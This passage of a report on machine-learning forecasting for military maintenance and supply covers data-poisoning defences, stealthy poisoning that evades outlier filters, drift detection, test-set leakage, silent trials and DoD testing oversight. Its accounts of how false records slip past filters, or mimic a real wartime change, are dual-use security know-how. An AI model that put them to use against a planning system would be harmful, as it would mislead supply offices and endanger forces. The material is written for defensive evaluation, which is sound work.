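In the flying-hours example there are ten true records and one false zero at 1,000 hours, so N is 11 and p is 1. If the random choice leaves out the true record at 500 hours and includes the false one, the fitted slope is 720 ÷ 460 = 1.57 parts per 100 hours, which predicts 15.7 parts at 1,000 hours. The false record's residual is therefore 15.7, and the largest residual among the true records is 4.3. TRIM drops the false record, brings back the one at 500 hours and fits a slope of exactly 2. The next round keeps the same ten records, so the procedure stops with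 the correct forecast of 20 parts.

On the three civilian datasets from the earlier poisoning experiments, TRIM's average squared error was within 1 per cent of the clean model's, or below it, in every test, and it ran in about 0.02 seconds. Older methods for handling outliers did much worse. On house prices, the attack raised one model's error about 60-fold, and Huber regression, which gives large residuals less influence than ordinary regression does, more than tripled that higher error.

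Jagielski and colleagues also proved a limit on the damage for ordinary regression, without the penalty terms that some versions add. If there are 20 false records for every 100 true ones, the best solution to TRIM's problem fits at least 80 of every 100 true records with an average squared error no more than 1.25 times the clean model's. TRIM may not find the best solution, though it came close in practice. More importantly for a supply office, the guarantee doesn't cover the other 20 true records, which could be from the months of heaviest flying.

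The developer also has to guess p, the number of poisoned records. If all eleven records are true and the developer guesses 1, TRIM still drops the one that fits worst.

### Poisoning that avoids outliers

TRIM assumes that false records fit the model worse than true ones. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that do less damage per record so that the false records are harder to detect. In the experiments, the attacker knew the training data and the model, but not which defence the developer used. One of the researchers worked at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory at the time, but the data were public and civilian, covering loans, heart disease, house prices and household appliances.

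The defences mostly failed, and against the stealthiest attacks most of them left the model less accurate than no defence at all. Even when the attacker made no effort to hide, some defences helped only while less than about 15 per cent of the data was false. This is probably because a large group of false records pulls the model towards itself, so that some true records have larger residuals than false ones and the defence removes the true records instead. In one simulated example, TRIM began to miss false records when they reached about 24 per cent of the data, although the researchers had given it the exact number of them.

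The stealthiest attacks also did the least damage, so a defence had little accuracy to recover, and if it caused even a small loss of its own, it was worse than no defence. Even so, the study is a good reason for developers to compare the model's accuracy with and without a filter instead of assuming that the filter helps.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a defence, BayesClean, which doesn't require the developer to guess p. It estimates how uncertain each prediction is, then accepts records close to the prediction and rejects those far from it. It leaves the records in between for someone to inspect, although the experiments rejected these too. BayesClean did better than most other defences when more than 20 to 30 per cent of the data was false. A method that uses a small set of trusted records also did well on most datasets. An air force could create such a set by having inspectors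 verify a few hundred repairs in person, though a set from peacetime would contain no wartime repairs.

The researchers split their data at random, so the underlying pattern of demand was the same in training and testing. This isolates the effect of the attack, but the results don't show how any of these defences would treat a real change in demand.

### Drift detection

Drift detection looks for such changes by comparing incoming data with the training data. A common tool is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each sample, it calculates the cumulative distribution F(x), the share of values that are no greater than x. The test statistic D is the largest gap between the two distributions:

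D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

The table compares the lengths of 100 flights in the training data with those of 50 recent flights, using invented numbers.

| Flight length (x) | Share of old flights up to x | Share of recent flights up to x | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| 2 hours | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| 3 hours | 95% | 70% | 25 points |
| 4 hours | 100% | 90% | 10 points |

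If no gap between these lengths is larger, D is 0.40. For samples of sizes n and m, the threshold that gives about a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm is

1.36 × √((n + m) ÷ (n × m)) = 1.36 × √(150 ÷ 5,000) = 0.24

The gap exceeds the threshold, so the test raises an alarm. With only 10 recent flights, the threshold would be 0.45 and the test would raise no alarm, which is a problem in the first days of a deployment. With 10,000 flights in each sample, a harmless gap of 0.02 would trigger an alarm. An office that tests 200 inputs separately should also expect about ten false alarms each time if nothing has changed.

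The test does not detect concept shift. In the earlier desert example, the wear readings may have the same distribution as at home while the parts wear out twice as fast. Detectors that track the model's errors instead of its inputs can catch concept shift, but only once the outcomes are known.

A drift alarm also doesn't show what caused the drift. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) points out that existing detectors cannot distinguish a real change from one that an attacker has simulated with false data. This is dangerous if the software responds automatically. Many detectors first issue a warning, and the system starts collecting recent records to train a replacement model. A second signal then puts the replacement into use. An attacker who sets off both signals could make the system replace a good model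 with one trained on false records. False data can also delay the response to a real change. Korycki and Krawczyk built a detector to resist injected records and report that it performed well on test data streams, none of which were military.

### Restoring an earlier model

If staff discover that a model has learned from false data, they can restore a version from before the attack, provided they saved each version with a list of its training records. Storage is cheap, and restoring a model can take minutes, while finding all the false records may take weeks.

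Staff also need to know when the attack began. If someone has been lowering recorded demand by 2 per cent a month for a year, last month's model is nearly as bad as this month's. Restoring the model from a year ago removes the effect of the false data, but also everything genuine the model has learned since. During a war, the last version that staff trust may date from peacetime. Where signed records make it possible, it is better to remove the false entries and retrain on the rest.

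### A false zero or a real war

In the flying-hours example, dropping the record that fits worst removed the false zero and restored the forecast of 20. Now suppose the eleventh record is true and shows that a squadron flew 1,000 hours and needed 40 parts in the first month of a war. The increase is realistic because most types of US aircraft in the Gulf War had about twice as many breaks per sortie as those at home. Keeping the record gives a slope of (770 + 400) ÷ 485 = 2.41.

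| Eleventh record (1,000 hours) | Forecast if kept | Forecast if dropped | True demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, 0 parts | 15.9 | 20 | 20 |
| True, 40 parts | 24.1 | 20 | 40 |

Dropping the wartime record returns the forecast to 20 and discards the only evidence of war. TRIM would drop it. The fitted line misses both the false record and the true one by 15.9 parts, in opposite directions, and TRIM uses only the size of the miss.

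Keeping the record is better, but 24.1 is still far below 40 because ten peacetime records outweigh one from the war. The developer could add a column for wartime operations so that the model learns a separate rate for them. That rate would then depend entirely on one record, so anyone who could falsify that record would control the wartime forecast.

Other methods have the same problem. A planner could use the median usage rate, but it is 2 parts per 100 hours whether the eleventh record is the false zero or the true 40, so the forecast is 20 either way. The median would not change until eleven wartime records had come in, outnumbering the ten from peacetime. In general, the more false records a method can tolerate, the more true wartime records it needs before its forecast changes.

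An enemy who wanted a supply office to waste money could enter a false demand of 40 at 1,000 hours. The eleven records would then be identical to those from a real war, so better statistics couldn't distinguish the two cases.

Chen and Liu (1993) studied how to tell a one-off outlier from a temporary change or a lasting shift in a series. They found that when the odd value comes near the end of the series, there may be too little information to tell which it is, and suggested that this may justify combining forecasts with human judgement. A few more months of data would show whether the higher demand lasted, but not whether it was real, since an attacker could keep entering false records.

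The speed of a change in the data does not reliably show whether drift or an attack caused it. The NSA suggests that gradual changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack. That may hold for many civilian systems, but the start of a war can change military data abruptly without any attack on the data, and a patient attacker can falsify records a little at a time.

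### Evidence from outside the data

To tell a wartime rise in demand from a falsified one, planners need evidence that the attacker could not have changed along with the demand record. Flight orders show whether the squadron deployed. A stock count shows whether 40 parts left the warehouse, and an inspection of the old parts shows whether they were worn out. Login records may show that the entry came from an account that should not have made it. Similar demand from other squadrons also helps, provided they don't all report through the same compromised system.

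Supply staff already have a channel for some of this evidence. An older supply manual, DoD (2004), explains how units can report special needs that demand history cannot predict, such as one-time training exercises and irregular rebuild programmes. Such a report can reach planners before the orders do. Planners would still have to verify who sent it, or the channel would become another way to enter false data.

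Planners have to order parts before the evidence arrives. In the earlier spares kit, each missing part cost $150,000 and each unused one $5,000. Stocking 20 parts when the squadron needs 40 would therefore cost $3 million, while stocking 40 when it needs 20 would cost $100,000. Planning for 40 is cheaper on average if the record showing that demand has more than about a 3 per cent chance of being true. Software could therefore hold records of suspiciously low demand back from training until somebody has checked them, but keep records of suspiciously high demand in the plan during the check. An attacker could exploit this rule to create surpluses, but these usually do less harm than shortages unless parts are so scarce that overstocking one squadron leaves another short.

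### Working without a reliable forecast

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. One way to calculate it is from past errors. If 95 of the last 100 peacetime forecasts were within 3 parts of the true demand, a forecast of 20 becomes a 95 per cent interval of 17 to 23. A planner can then stock for the upper end.

The stated probability holds only if future errors resemble past ones. Suppose peacetime errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 parts. If war raises average demand from 20 to 23, actual demand falls within the interval only about half the time, and if the average rises to 40, it almost never does. Even if the average stays at 20, doubling the spread cuts the coverage from 95 to 68 per cent. The interval still looks as precise as before because its width is based entirely on peacetime errors. Developers can widen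 it only once they have data on wartime errors.

False records can also make forecast intervals too wide. Chen and Liu cite earlier research showing that a single outlier can distort the intervals considerably even when it barely changes the forecast itself. An attacker might use this to make the intervals so wide that planners ignore them.

Software can also withhold a forecast when the input is unlike anything in the training data. If the records stop at 1,000 flying hours and a squadron plans 1,500, the software passes the case to a planner. This prevents some confident mistakes, but it doesn't help when the input is familiar and only the outcome is unusual, such as a demand for 40 parts at 1,000 hours. Planners would also receive the most cases at the start of a war, when they are busiest.

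A simpler model may be a good substitute for a complicated one that staff no longer trust. In RAND's test on the A-10C, the Air Force's existing method did nearly as well as machine learning once it had fresh data. A planner can recalculate a plain usage rate by hand and see which records changed it. But simple models can still be poisoned, since the false zero distorted a model with only one learned parameter.

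For maintenance, the usual fallback is a fixed schedule. Mechanics who replace a part every 800 hours do not rely on its sensors, so false readings can't cause them to leave it in, but they will discard many good parts. The schedule also depends on a forecast of how long parts last. If a part lasts 1,000 hours at home but only 500 in the desert, somebody has to shorten the 800-hour schedule there.

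Safety stock, a reserve beyond expected demand, protects against a bad forecast whatever the cause. It suits parts whose demand is too rare or irregular to forecast well. SupplyChainBrain describes a system for such parts that LMI helped DLA develop, which considers need and risk and balances the money tied up in stock, the number of purchases and the time units wait. The account comes from the contractor's side and favours it. The reserve costs money and takes up storage space, and it may be too small for a war if planners calculate it from peacetime variation. If the software calculates the reserve from the same records as the forecast, poisoned data showing falsely low demand would shrink both. Planners can avoid this by basing a minimum on something other than past orders, such as the number of aircraft, with two pumps for every ten.

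## Testing a model before and during use

The safety stock a force needs depends on how wrong its forecasts are likely to be. Developers usually estimate forecast error by setting aside some records as a test set, training the model on the rest, and comparing its predictions for the test set with what happened. The result is a fair guide to later performance only if the test records differ from the training records as much as the cases in use will.

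### Why a random split flatters a model

Choosing a test set at random is easiest and works when records are unrelated, but maintenance records come in groups, such as hundreds of readings from one pump. If some of those readings go into training and others into testing, the model can score well by recognising the pump instead of the fault. This is a form of leakage, in which training gives the model information about the test cases that it would not have in use.

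Sensor data make leakage worse because developers often cut them into overlapping windows. If each window holds 30 readings and starts one reading after the previous one, neighbouring windows share 29 readings. If software then randomly assigns 70 per cent of the windows to training, the chance that at least one of a test window's two neighbours is in the training set is 1 − 0.3², or 91 per cent.

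In *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning*, Shamim, Nuruzzaman and colleagues (2026) measured how a model's accuracy depends on the way data is divided between training and testing. They used laboratory data from a NASA bearing test that ran until failure, and the model had to identify the stage of the run from the vibration. When the researchers randomly assigned overlapping windows of the record to training or testing, the model was right 99.9 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell to an average of 30 per cent, about what guessing among three stages would achieve, when they cut the record into 44 separate blocks and assigned whole blocks instead. They attribute the unstable results partly to the small amount of data. All the blocks also came from one run, so even the stricter test does not show how the model would do on a different bearing.

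A stricter split usually leaves fewer machines to train on, which could lower the score by itself. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, ruled this out by keeping the trained model fixed and changing only the test set. They scored the model by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen faulty case above a randomly chosen case without that fault, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The table shows their results for laboratory recordings from Paderborn University, using either the raw vibration or a version processed to bring out the repeated knocks of a damaged bearing.

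| Test recordings | Raw vibration | Processed vibration |
|---|---|---|
| Bearings absent from training | 54% | 77% |
| Same bearings, different operating conditions | 87% | 88% |
| Same bearings and conditions, repeated recording | 99% | 100% |
| Unused parts of the training recordings | 99% | 100% |

The model that scored almost perfectly on familiar bearings did barely better than guessing on new ones. Leakage also hid the benefit of the processing, so a developer relying on the last two rows could easily have chosen the wrong version.

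Testing a model under new operating conditions still overstates its performance if the bearings are the same ones used in training, as the second row shows. An air force could make this mistake by training a model on aircraft at home and testing it on those same aircraft in the desert.

The gap was smaller on a more varied dataset from the University of Ottawa, where the raw-vibration score was 87 per cent on new bearings and almost 100 per cent with leakage. Vieira and colleagues also found that training on more bearings improved results on new ones, even with about the same total amount of training. Readings from another 40 pumps would therefore probably help a force more than many more readings from the pumps it already monitors.

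This kind of leakage is common in published research. Of 18 bearing papers from 2025 that Vieira and colleagues examined, eight split the data at random, nine split them by operating condition and one did not explain its split. All 18 papers reported scores above 94 per cent. The sample is small, and the researchers picked only ten of the papers at random, but two earlier reviews found the same problem in most of the studies they covered. A few studies of the Paderborn data report strong results when training and testing on separate bearings, including an accuracy of 98.3 per cent in one case, but Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce those results.

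### Splits by machine, base and date

A test split should match the way a force will use the model.

| Test set | What the score estimates | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Random records | Performance on gaps in familiar records | Performance on new machines or at later dates |
| Machines absent from training | Performance on similar machines in similar use | The effect of a new base or a later year |
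| A base absent from training | Performance after a move to a comparable base | The effect of conditions found at none of the bases |
| Records after a cut-off date (a backtest) | Performance if staff had started using the model on that date | The effect of changes larger than those in the test period |

Training and test data do not always have to come from different machines. If an air force will use a model only on the 50 aircraft it already monitors, the model can be trained on earlier records from those aircraft and tested on later ones. If mechanics will fit new pumps to those aircraft, the test data also needs to include pumps that are absent from the training data.

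Strict splits between training and test data leave few failures to test on. Suppose ten bases record 200 failures over five years, spread evenly. Holding out one base's final year gives only four failures for testing. Developers can repeat the test for each base, training each time only on the other bases' earlier records, which raises the total to 40. But if all ten bases were at peace, none of these tests covers wartime conditions.

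Splitting data by date can also put the same reading in both the training and test sets if a window of readings crosses the boundary. *Time-Series Foundation Model Embeddings for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2026), which used civilian data from two Nokia devices, assigned roughly the first 85 per cent of the data to training and the rest to testing, and discarded windows that crossed the boundary to prevent this overlap.

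A backtest can also leak outcomes from after the training cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 31 December, and a pump vibrates strongly on 20 December and fails on 10 January. A model trained on the cut-off date could not have learned from that failure, so a valid backtest would treat the pump as a censored record, still working at the end of December. It would also use the fault codes as they stood that day, without mechanics' later corrections.

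Other leaks are harder to see. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) describes a test that kept the training and test engines separate. But the researchers used the first fifth of each engine's life to learn how its readings normally varied with operating conditions. That meant 40 cycles for an engine that lasted 200 and 60 for one that lasted 300, but nobody knows an engine's lifespan in advance. They disclose the problem and plan to repeat the test with a fixed number of early cycles. They also acknowledge that they used the same fleet to choose sensors and report results. When developers try many versions on the same test data, the best score is partly luck. They can avoid this by keeping a final test set that they use only once.

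### How fast maintenance records go out of date

In a 2024 volume on cybersecurity, part of the same series as its study of predictive maintenance, RAND proposed a way to measure how quickly data lose their value. Developers divide dated records into successive segments and test how a model's performance changes over time. They use the resulting decay rate to estimate how long the model will last before it needs complete retraining.

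RAND found that data for detecting network intrusions and malicious software shift over time, and that how recent the data are matters as well as how good they are. If only recent records are useful, developers have fewer to train on, which limits how well the model can perform.

In an invented example, a maintenance model trained on 2021 records catches 90 per cent of failures on other machines that year, 86 per cent in 2022, 82 per cent in 2023 and 78 per cent in 2024. It loses four points a year, so if the force needs to catch at least 80 per cent of failures, the model meets that requirement for two and a half years. Developers should repeat the test with other starting years, since one unusual year could distort the estimate.

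The method would be harder to use for maintenance because failures are rare. If a fleet has 20 failures a year and the model catches 18, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true catch rate runs from 68 to 99 per cent. A fall to 16 the next year could easily be due to chance. Testers also learn the outcomes late, and they never learn many of them because mechanics replace the part before it can fail.

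A model that predicts pump failures may lose accuracy less steadily than one that detects malicious software. Malicious software changes continually as its makers adapt, but a pump may behave the same way for years until a redesign or a deployment changes it. The age of a pump's records is therefore a poor measure of whether they are still useful. A force could instead measure how much accuracy its model lost after each past redesign or move. A rate of decay measured in peacetime would not apply to a war that begins next month, and a rule that discards old records could remove the only wartime data a force has.

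### What 90 per cent accuracy means

A time-segment test also needs a suitable measure of performance. Accuracy alone can mislead, including the benchmark of nearly 90 per cent that Gazzetta attributes to General Swan of the Marine Corps. Suppose a fleet of 100 aircraft has ten months of records, or 1,000 aircraft-months, and a part fails in 20 of them. Three models could each be right 90 per cent of the time and still differ greatly in how many of those failures they predict.

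| Model | Failures caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 980) | Accuracy | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never raises an alarm | 0 | 0 | 98% | No alarms |
| Catches nothing | 0 | 80 | 90% | 0% |
| Right on 90% of failures and 90% of non-failures | 18 | 98 | 90% | 15.5% |
| Catches everything | 20 | 100 | 90% | 16.7% |
| Third model after a shift, right on 80% of non-failures | 18 | 196 | 80.2% | 8.4% |

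Even the third model raises more than five false alarms for every real one because non-failures are so common. If Swan meant that 90 per cent of alarms should be real, a model that caught 18 failures could raise only two false alarms, so it would have to correctly classify 99.8 per cent of non-failures.

The shift turns a small saving into a large loss at the fuel-pump costs given earlier, $100,000 for a breakdown away from base and $15,000 for a planned replacement. Before the shift, replacing the pump after each of the 116 alarms costs $1.74 million and prevents $1.8 million in breakdowns, a saving of $60,000. After the shift there are 214 alarms, and replacing every pump costs $1.41 million more than it saves. If mechanics could inspect a pump reliably for $1,000 and replace only the worn ones, the model would still save about $1.3 million after the shift. Whether a model is worth using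 can therefore depend on how easily mechanics can inspect the part.

The share of alarms that are real can also rise without the model improving. If war doubled the number of failures to 40 and the third model remained right on 90 per cent of each group, it would catch 36 failures and raise 96 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real would rise to 27 per cent, but the model would miss four failures instead of two. Testers should therefore report the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately, and then work out how many alarms mechanics would receive.

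On new Paderborn bearings, Vieira and colleagues set the decision threshold so that their best model caught 90 per cent of faults. Its false-alarm rate was then 24 per cent for inner-ring faults and 60 per cent for outer-ring faults. At those rates, the fleet in the example would have about 235 or 589 false alarms, respectively. These were laboratory tests of detecting existing damage, not forecasting it, but they show that a model that catches most faults can still raise many false alarms.

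### Simulated wartime use

If testers have no wartime records, they can start by testing the model on the hardest conditions in the records they do have. For example, if aircraft usually fly 10 to 40 hours a month, developers can train the model on months below 30 hours and test it on the rest. Comparing its predictions with real outcomes shows how well it extrapolates to heavier flying than it was trained on.

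To go further, they have to simulate the conditions. One model in the earlier desert example forecast remaining life from measured wear, assuming the usual wear rate. For a part with 8 units of wear, its forecast is 50 hours too long if parts wear a third faster than in training, and 100 hours too long if they wear twice as fast. A force that can tolerate a 50-hour error could therefore set a rough limit for using the model at wear a third faster than in training. This limit is more useful than a single pass mark because staff can compare it with the wear rate they measure on deployment.

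Tests should also cover smaller changes. The National Academies warn that even a sensor software update can change the data, and that slight extra noise can confuse a model. Testers can pass old readings through the new software, or add noise, and see whether the forecasts change. They should also count how often the model detects unfamiliar data and withholds its forecast, since the National Academies report that models can't do this reliably.

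A simulation relies on assumptions that people choose, and those assumptions can be wrong. Before the Gulf War, some analysts expected aircraft to need fewer repairs per sortie in combat. A stress test based on that expectation could have approved a spare-parts kit that was far too small. Testers can reduce this risk by trying many scenarios, including some in which demand rises for one part and falls for another. A model that fails under mild stress is not ready for use. Even passing every test does not rule out failure in a war whose conditions nobody simulated.

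### Deliberately corrupted copies

To test for poisoning, developers can corrupt a copy of the training data and retrain the model on it. They know which records are false, so they can measure how far each forecast moves and check whether their safeguards find the tampering. In the earlier fleet of 100 pumps, withholding five failures nearly doubled the estimated time between failures. Testers could compare that result with the effect of removing five records at random, which would take out half a failure on average. The difference shows how much more harm deliberate tampering does than ordinary loss of the same number of records.

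The copy should also include plausible wartime records. Without them, testers might rate a filter highly for catching nine of ten false records and miss that it also rejects nine of ten true reports of doubled demand.

A separate test set helps only if it is clean. If the attacker who understated all demand in the flying-hours example had altered the test records in the same way, the model's forecasts would match them and appear perfect. The test set therefore needs independent figures, such as warehouse counts.

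For backdoors, the National Academies recommend that testers simulate an attack that makes a model fail and check whether its monitoring software detects the failure. They suggest this test for attacks that reduce overall performance. To catch a backdoor that affects only one part, the software would have to check each part separately.

Testers cannot try every possible trigger. Even if a trigger consisted only of rises, falls and unchanged values over 12 monthly steps, there would be 3¹², or 531,441, patterns for one part and about 282 billion for two parts together. The National Academies therefore rely on restricting access to the data and on red teams, specialists who act as attackers and look for weaknesses that the standard tests should cover. If a red team finds no weaknesses, this shows only that the model withstood the attacks the team tried.

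Tests of how well a model resists deliberately altered inputs also go out of date. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) examined models that detect malicious Android software. As the gap between the training and test dates grew, the models became less accurate on both ordinary and altered inputs. Retraining on a growing set of data reduced the loss of robustness but did not eliminate it. The study did not use maintenance data, but its results are a good reason to repeat these tests after the equipment or its use changes.

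### Silent trials

In a silent trial, software makes forecasts on live data, but mechanics and buyers don't act on them. Testers later compare the stored forecasts with what happened. This avoids the earlier problem in which a forecast leads to a repair and so prevents the failure that would have confirmed it. It also exposes the model to late and missing entries that developers may have cleaned up in the data for a backtest.

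The drawback is that testing takes a long time. A fleet of 100 aircraft with a 2 per cent monthly failure rate has only 20 failures in ten months. To estimate a catch rate of about 90 per cent to within 5 points, testers need about 140 failures, or nearly six years of data. They can measure false alarms much sooner, since the 980 aircraft-months without a failure in the first ten months give that rate to within about 2 points. Demand forecasts have another delay, because nobody can score an eight-month forecast until eight months later.

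Keeping a trial silent is also hard to justify if the software predicts a fault that could cause a crash. A force could send those alarms to an engineer who may order an inspection, but if the engineer replaces a part, its record is censored, meaning that no one learns when the part would have failed. Scheduled replacements censor other records even in a completely silent trial.

Testing can continue once mechanics start to use the forecasts. Workshops can measure the wear on parts they remove after an alarm, and inspectors can examine a random sample of parts that triggered no alarm. If they inspect 50 of those and find none worn, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 6 per cent are worn. Developers can also run a new version alongside the old one, without acting on its forecasts, before they switch to it. These checks can't measure wartime performance until a war starts,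 but a log already in use would record the first changes.

### Exercises with maintainers

A silent trial can't show what mechanics would do with the forecasts. Suppose the model catches 18 of 20 failures, but mechanics act on only half of its alarms because most are false. If they can't tell the real alarms from the rest, they prevent about nine failures. Mechanics can also make the opposite mistake, over-reliance, by following the software even when the part in front of them shows that the forecast is wrong.

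An exercise can measure how often mechanics accept a wrong forecast and how often they ignore a correct alarm. Testers give one group of mechanics parts whose condition the testers already know, along with software forecasts that are sometimes deliberately wrong. A second group examines the same parts without the software. Suppose 20 pumps are worn and the software wrongly calls them all healthy. If the second group finds 16 of the worn pumps and the first group finds only nine, reliance on the software has caused the first group to miss seven more.

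A more accurate model may make over-reliance worse. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary on AI in military command, draws on work by John Zerilli and colleagues to argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable. People monitor a system less closely when it seldom fails, and their own skills may fade. Pfaff reports no experiment with maintainers. Unlike commanders, who cannot inspect an enemy's intentions, mechanics can often inspect a part, but this advantage shrinks if they stop inspecting parts that the software rates as healthy.

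The rarity of errors in service also makes realistic exercises difficult. If the software is wrong in one case in five during an exercise, participants soon become suspicious. In service, it might be wrong about a healthy-looking part once in several hundred cases, after months in which checking seemed pointless. Testers could hide occasional known cases in ordinary workshop training, but they would have to ensure that no faulty part reached an aircraft. Even then, the results would come from peacetime crews with time to check.

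### The Air Force's ability to run these tests

At the Air Force's request, the National Academies produced *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), which includes the chapter on technical risks cited above. The study credits the service with 75 years of rigorous testing, backed by specialist staff, steady funding and dedicated organisations. But according to Federal News Network, it also found that the Air Force lacked the processes and infrastructure to test AI with nearly the rigour it applied to other weapon systems. The existing facilities were designed for physical weapons. Predictive models need different testing, since a model that developers retrain every month may need testing 12 times a year.

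The study that the National Academies announced in *U.S. Department of the Air Force Must Invest in Artificial Intelligence Development* (Blatt, 2023) mainly recommended immediate and sustained investment in staff, digital infrastructure, testing processes, experiments and standards suited to AI.

The Air Force has made incomplete progress in predictive maintenance since then. It has an office and a plan, but GAO still considers its metrics and monitoring unfinished. The service may have advanced further in testing other kinds of AI.

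Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024), a group that included a member of the Pentagon's operational test office, argue that many methods for testing machine learning are inadequate for DOD programmes because one organisation develops the system and another tests it. A government tester who receives only the finished model can still run a silent trial or an exercise with mechanics. But without the training data, the tester can't check whether the same pumps appear in both the training and test sets, or retrain the model on a corrupted copy of that data.

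## Assurance cases, official rules and contracts

Even a tester with full access to a model and its training data can only report how the model performed. Someone still has to decide which uses those results justify, for which equipment and under which conditions. An assurance case sets out that decision as a structured argument. It starts with a claim about one stated use, breaks it into smaller claims that must all hold, and gives the evidence for each.

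### An assurance case for ranking inspections

In this invented example, an air force has 60 single-engined fighters at two home bases and wants a model to suggest which engines mechanics should inspect first. The claim is that the model may rank engine inspections for these aircraft at these bases, as long as every engine still gets its scheduled inspection on time.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would void the case |
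|---|---|---|
| Data: the records represent these engines | Serial numbers that match the inventory; 200 entries checked against workshop paperwork | A redesigned part, or a new way of recording faults |
| Performance: the ranking puts worn engines near the top | A backtest and a six-month silent trial | A dustier base, or more than 40 flying hours per aircraft a month |
| Security: false records would probably come to light | Signed entries; a test on a deliberately corrupted copy | A stolen account, or unsigned records in the training data |
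| Monitoring: staff would notice if the ranking stopped working | Monthly inspection results for engines ranked low; a named person who answers drift alarms | Two months without those results |
| Fallback: mechanics can work without the model | A week's exercise using the usual inspection order | Too few staff to keep to the fixed schedule |

If the squadron deploys to a desert base, the assurance case no longer holds, and mechanics return to the usual order until there is evidence from the new conditions. It is better to set such limits in peacetime, because a commander at the start of a war will have little time to work out whether last year's test still applies.

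In the silent trial, mechanics inspect all 60 engines without seeing the model's ranking and find 10 worn. Seven of these are among the 20 engines the model ranked highest. A ranking unrelated to wear would put seven or more there only about 1 per cent of the time, so the model probably does better than chance.

The same result would not justify skipping the 40 engines ranked lowest, because three of those engines were worn. It also would not justify a promise to put 70 per cent of worn engines in the top 20, because with only ten worn engines, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that share runs from 35 to 93 per cent.

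### Arguments written to reach the wanted conclusion

The people who write an assurance case usually want the system approved, and they choose the claim, the sub-claims and the evidence, so they can mislead without lying. In the example, they could check all 200 entries at the better-run base, report that 98 per cent were correct and never check the other base.

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and the UK Ministry of Defence had recently completed a safety case (an assurance case about safety) for the Nimrod. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the key dangers. Those involved had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway, and had treated the work as paperwork.

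An independent challenger from outside the programme is meant to prevent this by looking for reasons to reject the argument. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, but Haddon-Cave found that the company had supported the case without properly checking it. A useful challenger needs the expertise to understand the model, access to the data behind it and the authority to withhold approval.

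### DOD's testing manual

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing of AI-enabled systems, is the closest thing to a US rule requiring such evidence. Operational testing examines whether a system works for its real users in realistic conditions. The manual took effect on 9 December 2024, binds every part of the department and is not limited to weapons. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still included it in July 2026 with no recorded changes.

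The manual requires much of the evidence in the engine example. Testers must keep a test set that is hidden from developers, shares no cases with the training data and includes unfamiliar conditions. Programmes must supply a data card, which covers the data's origin, collection and labelling, and a model card, which covers the model's intended use and limits. Test plans must cover accidental and malicious data poisoning, how often developers retrain the model and what retesting follows. Once the system is in use, test organisations must support drift detection and rollback to an earlier version.

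The manual sets no minimum accuracy, so each programme chooses its own measures. It also doesn't require anyone to assemble the evidence into an assurance case. A programme could therefore complete every document without making clear which uses the results justify.

Its coverage of maintenance and supply software is uneven. It counts even simple linear models as possible AI, so the one-line demand forecast from flying hours could qualify. But it applies to systems that DOD buys through its formal acquisition processes, and most of the AI efforts in maintenance and supply that the Air Force still calls experiments or market research may not have reached that stage. It also excludes generative AI, including logistics assistants built on language models, until suitable test procedures mature.

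DOD's January 2026 AI strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute, according to the War on the Rocks commentary *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. The manual is department policy, so the board could presumably waive parts of it. There appears to be no public record of a waiver for a maintenance or supply model.

### Cuts at the operational test office

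The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the office that issued the manual, is DOD's independent authority on whether new weapons work. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The number had risen to 45 by September. The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 the next year, partly because some had finished testing or been cancelled.

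Remaining staff told auditors that they had more programmes to oversee, some outside their expertise. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concluded that the cuts limit how closely the office can examine systems. Stopping work on a support contract also disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months. GAO found a greater risk that faults would go undetected, but did not identify any system that had reached troops with an undetected fault.

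The cuts probably affect maintenance and supply models only indirectly. The office reviews and approves test plans only for programmes on its oversight list of weapon systems. A stand-alone forecasting tool is unlikely to be on that list, although a tool developed as part of a new aircraft might be tested with the aircraft. For other tools, the service that wants the software also arranges the testing. The cuts could matter more for future rules, because they abolished the directorate that handled policy and emerging technologies, and the manual still needs procedures for generative AI.

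Outsiders will also find it harder to judge the office's work. The Pentagon ended public access to its testing reports in August 2026, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026).

A second route to oversight is DOD's Responsible AI policy, which is meant to make AI safe and trustworthy. The policy covers AI in general. The department's chief AI office provides guidance but leaves each service to carry it out, as GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* explained in October 2026. DOD had reported 378 uses of AI by February. At that time, the office overseeing responsible use had filled only three of its ten posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Three people could not examine hundreds of systems in any detail, so most of the checking depends on the services.

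### Other rules and guidance

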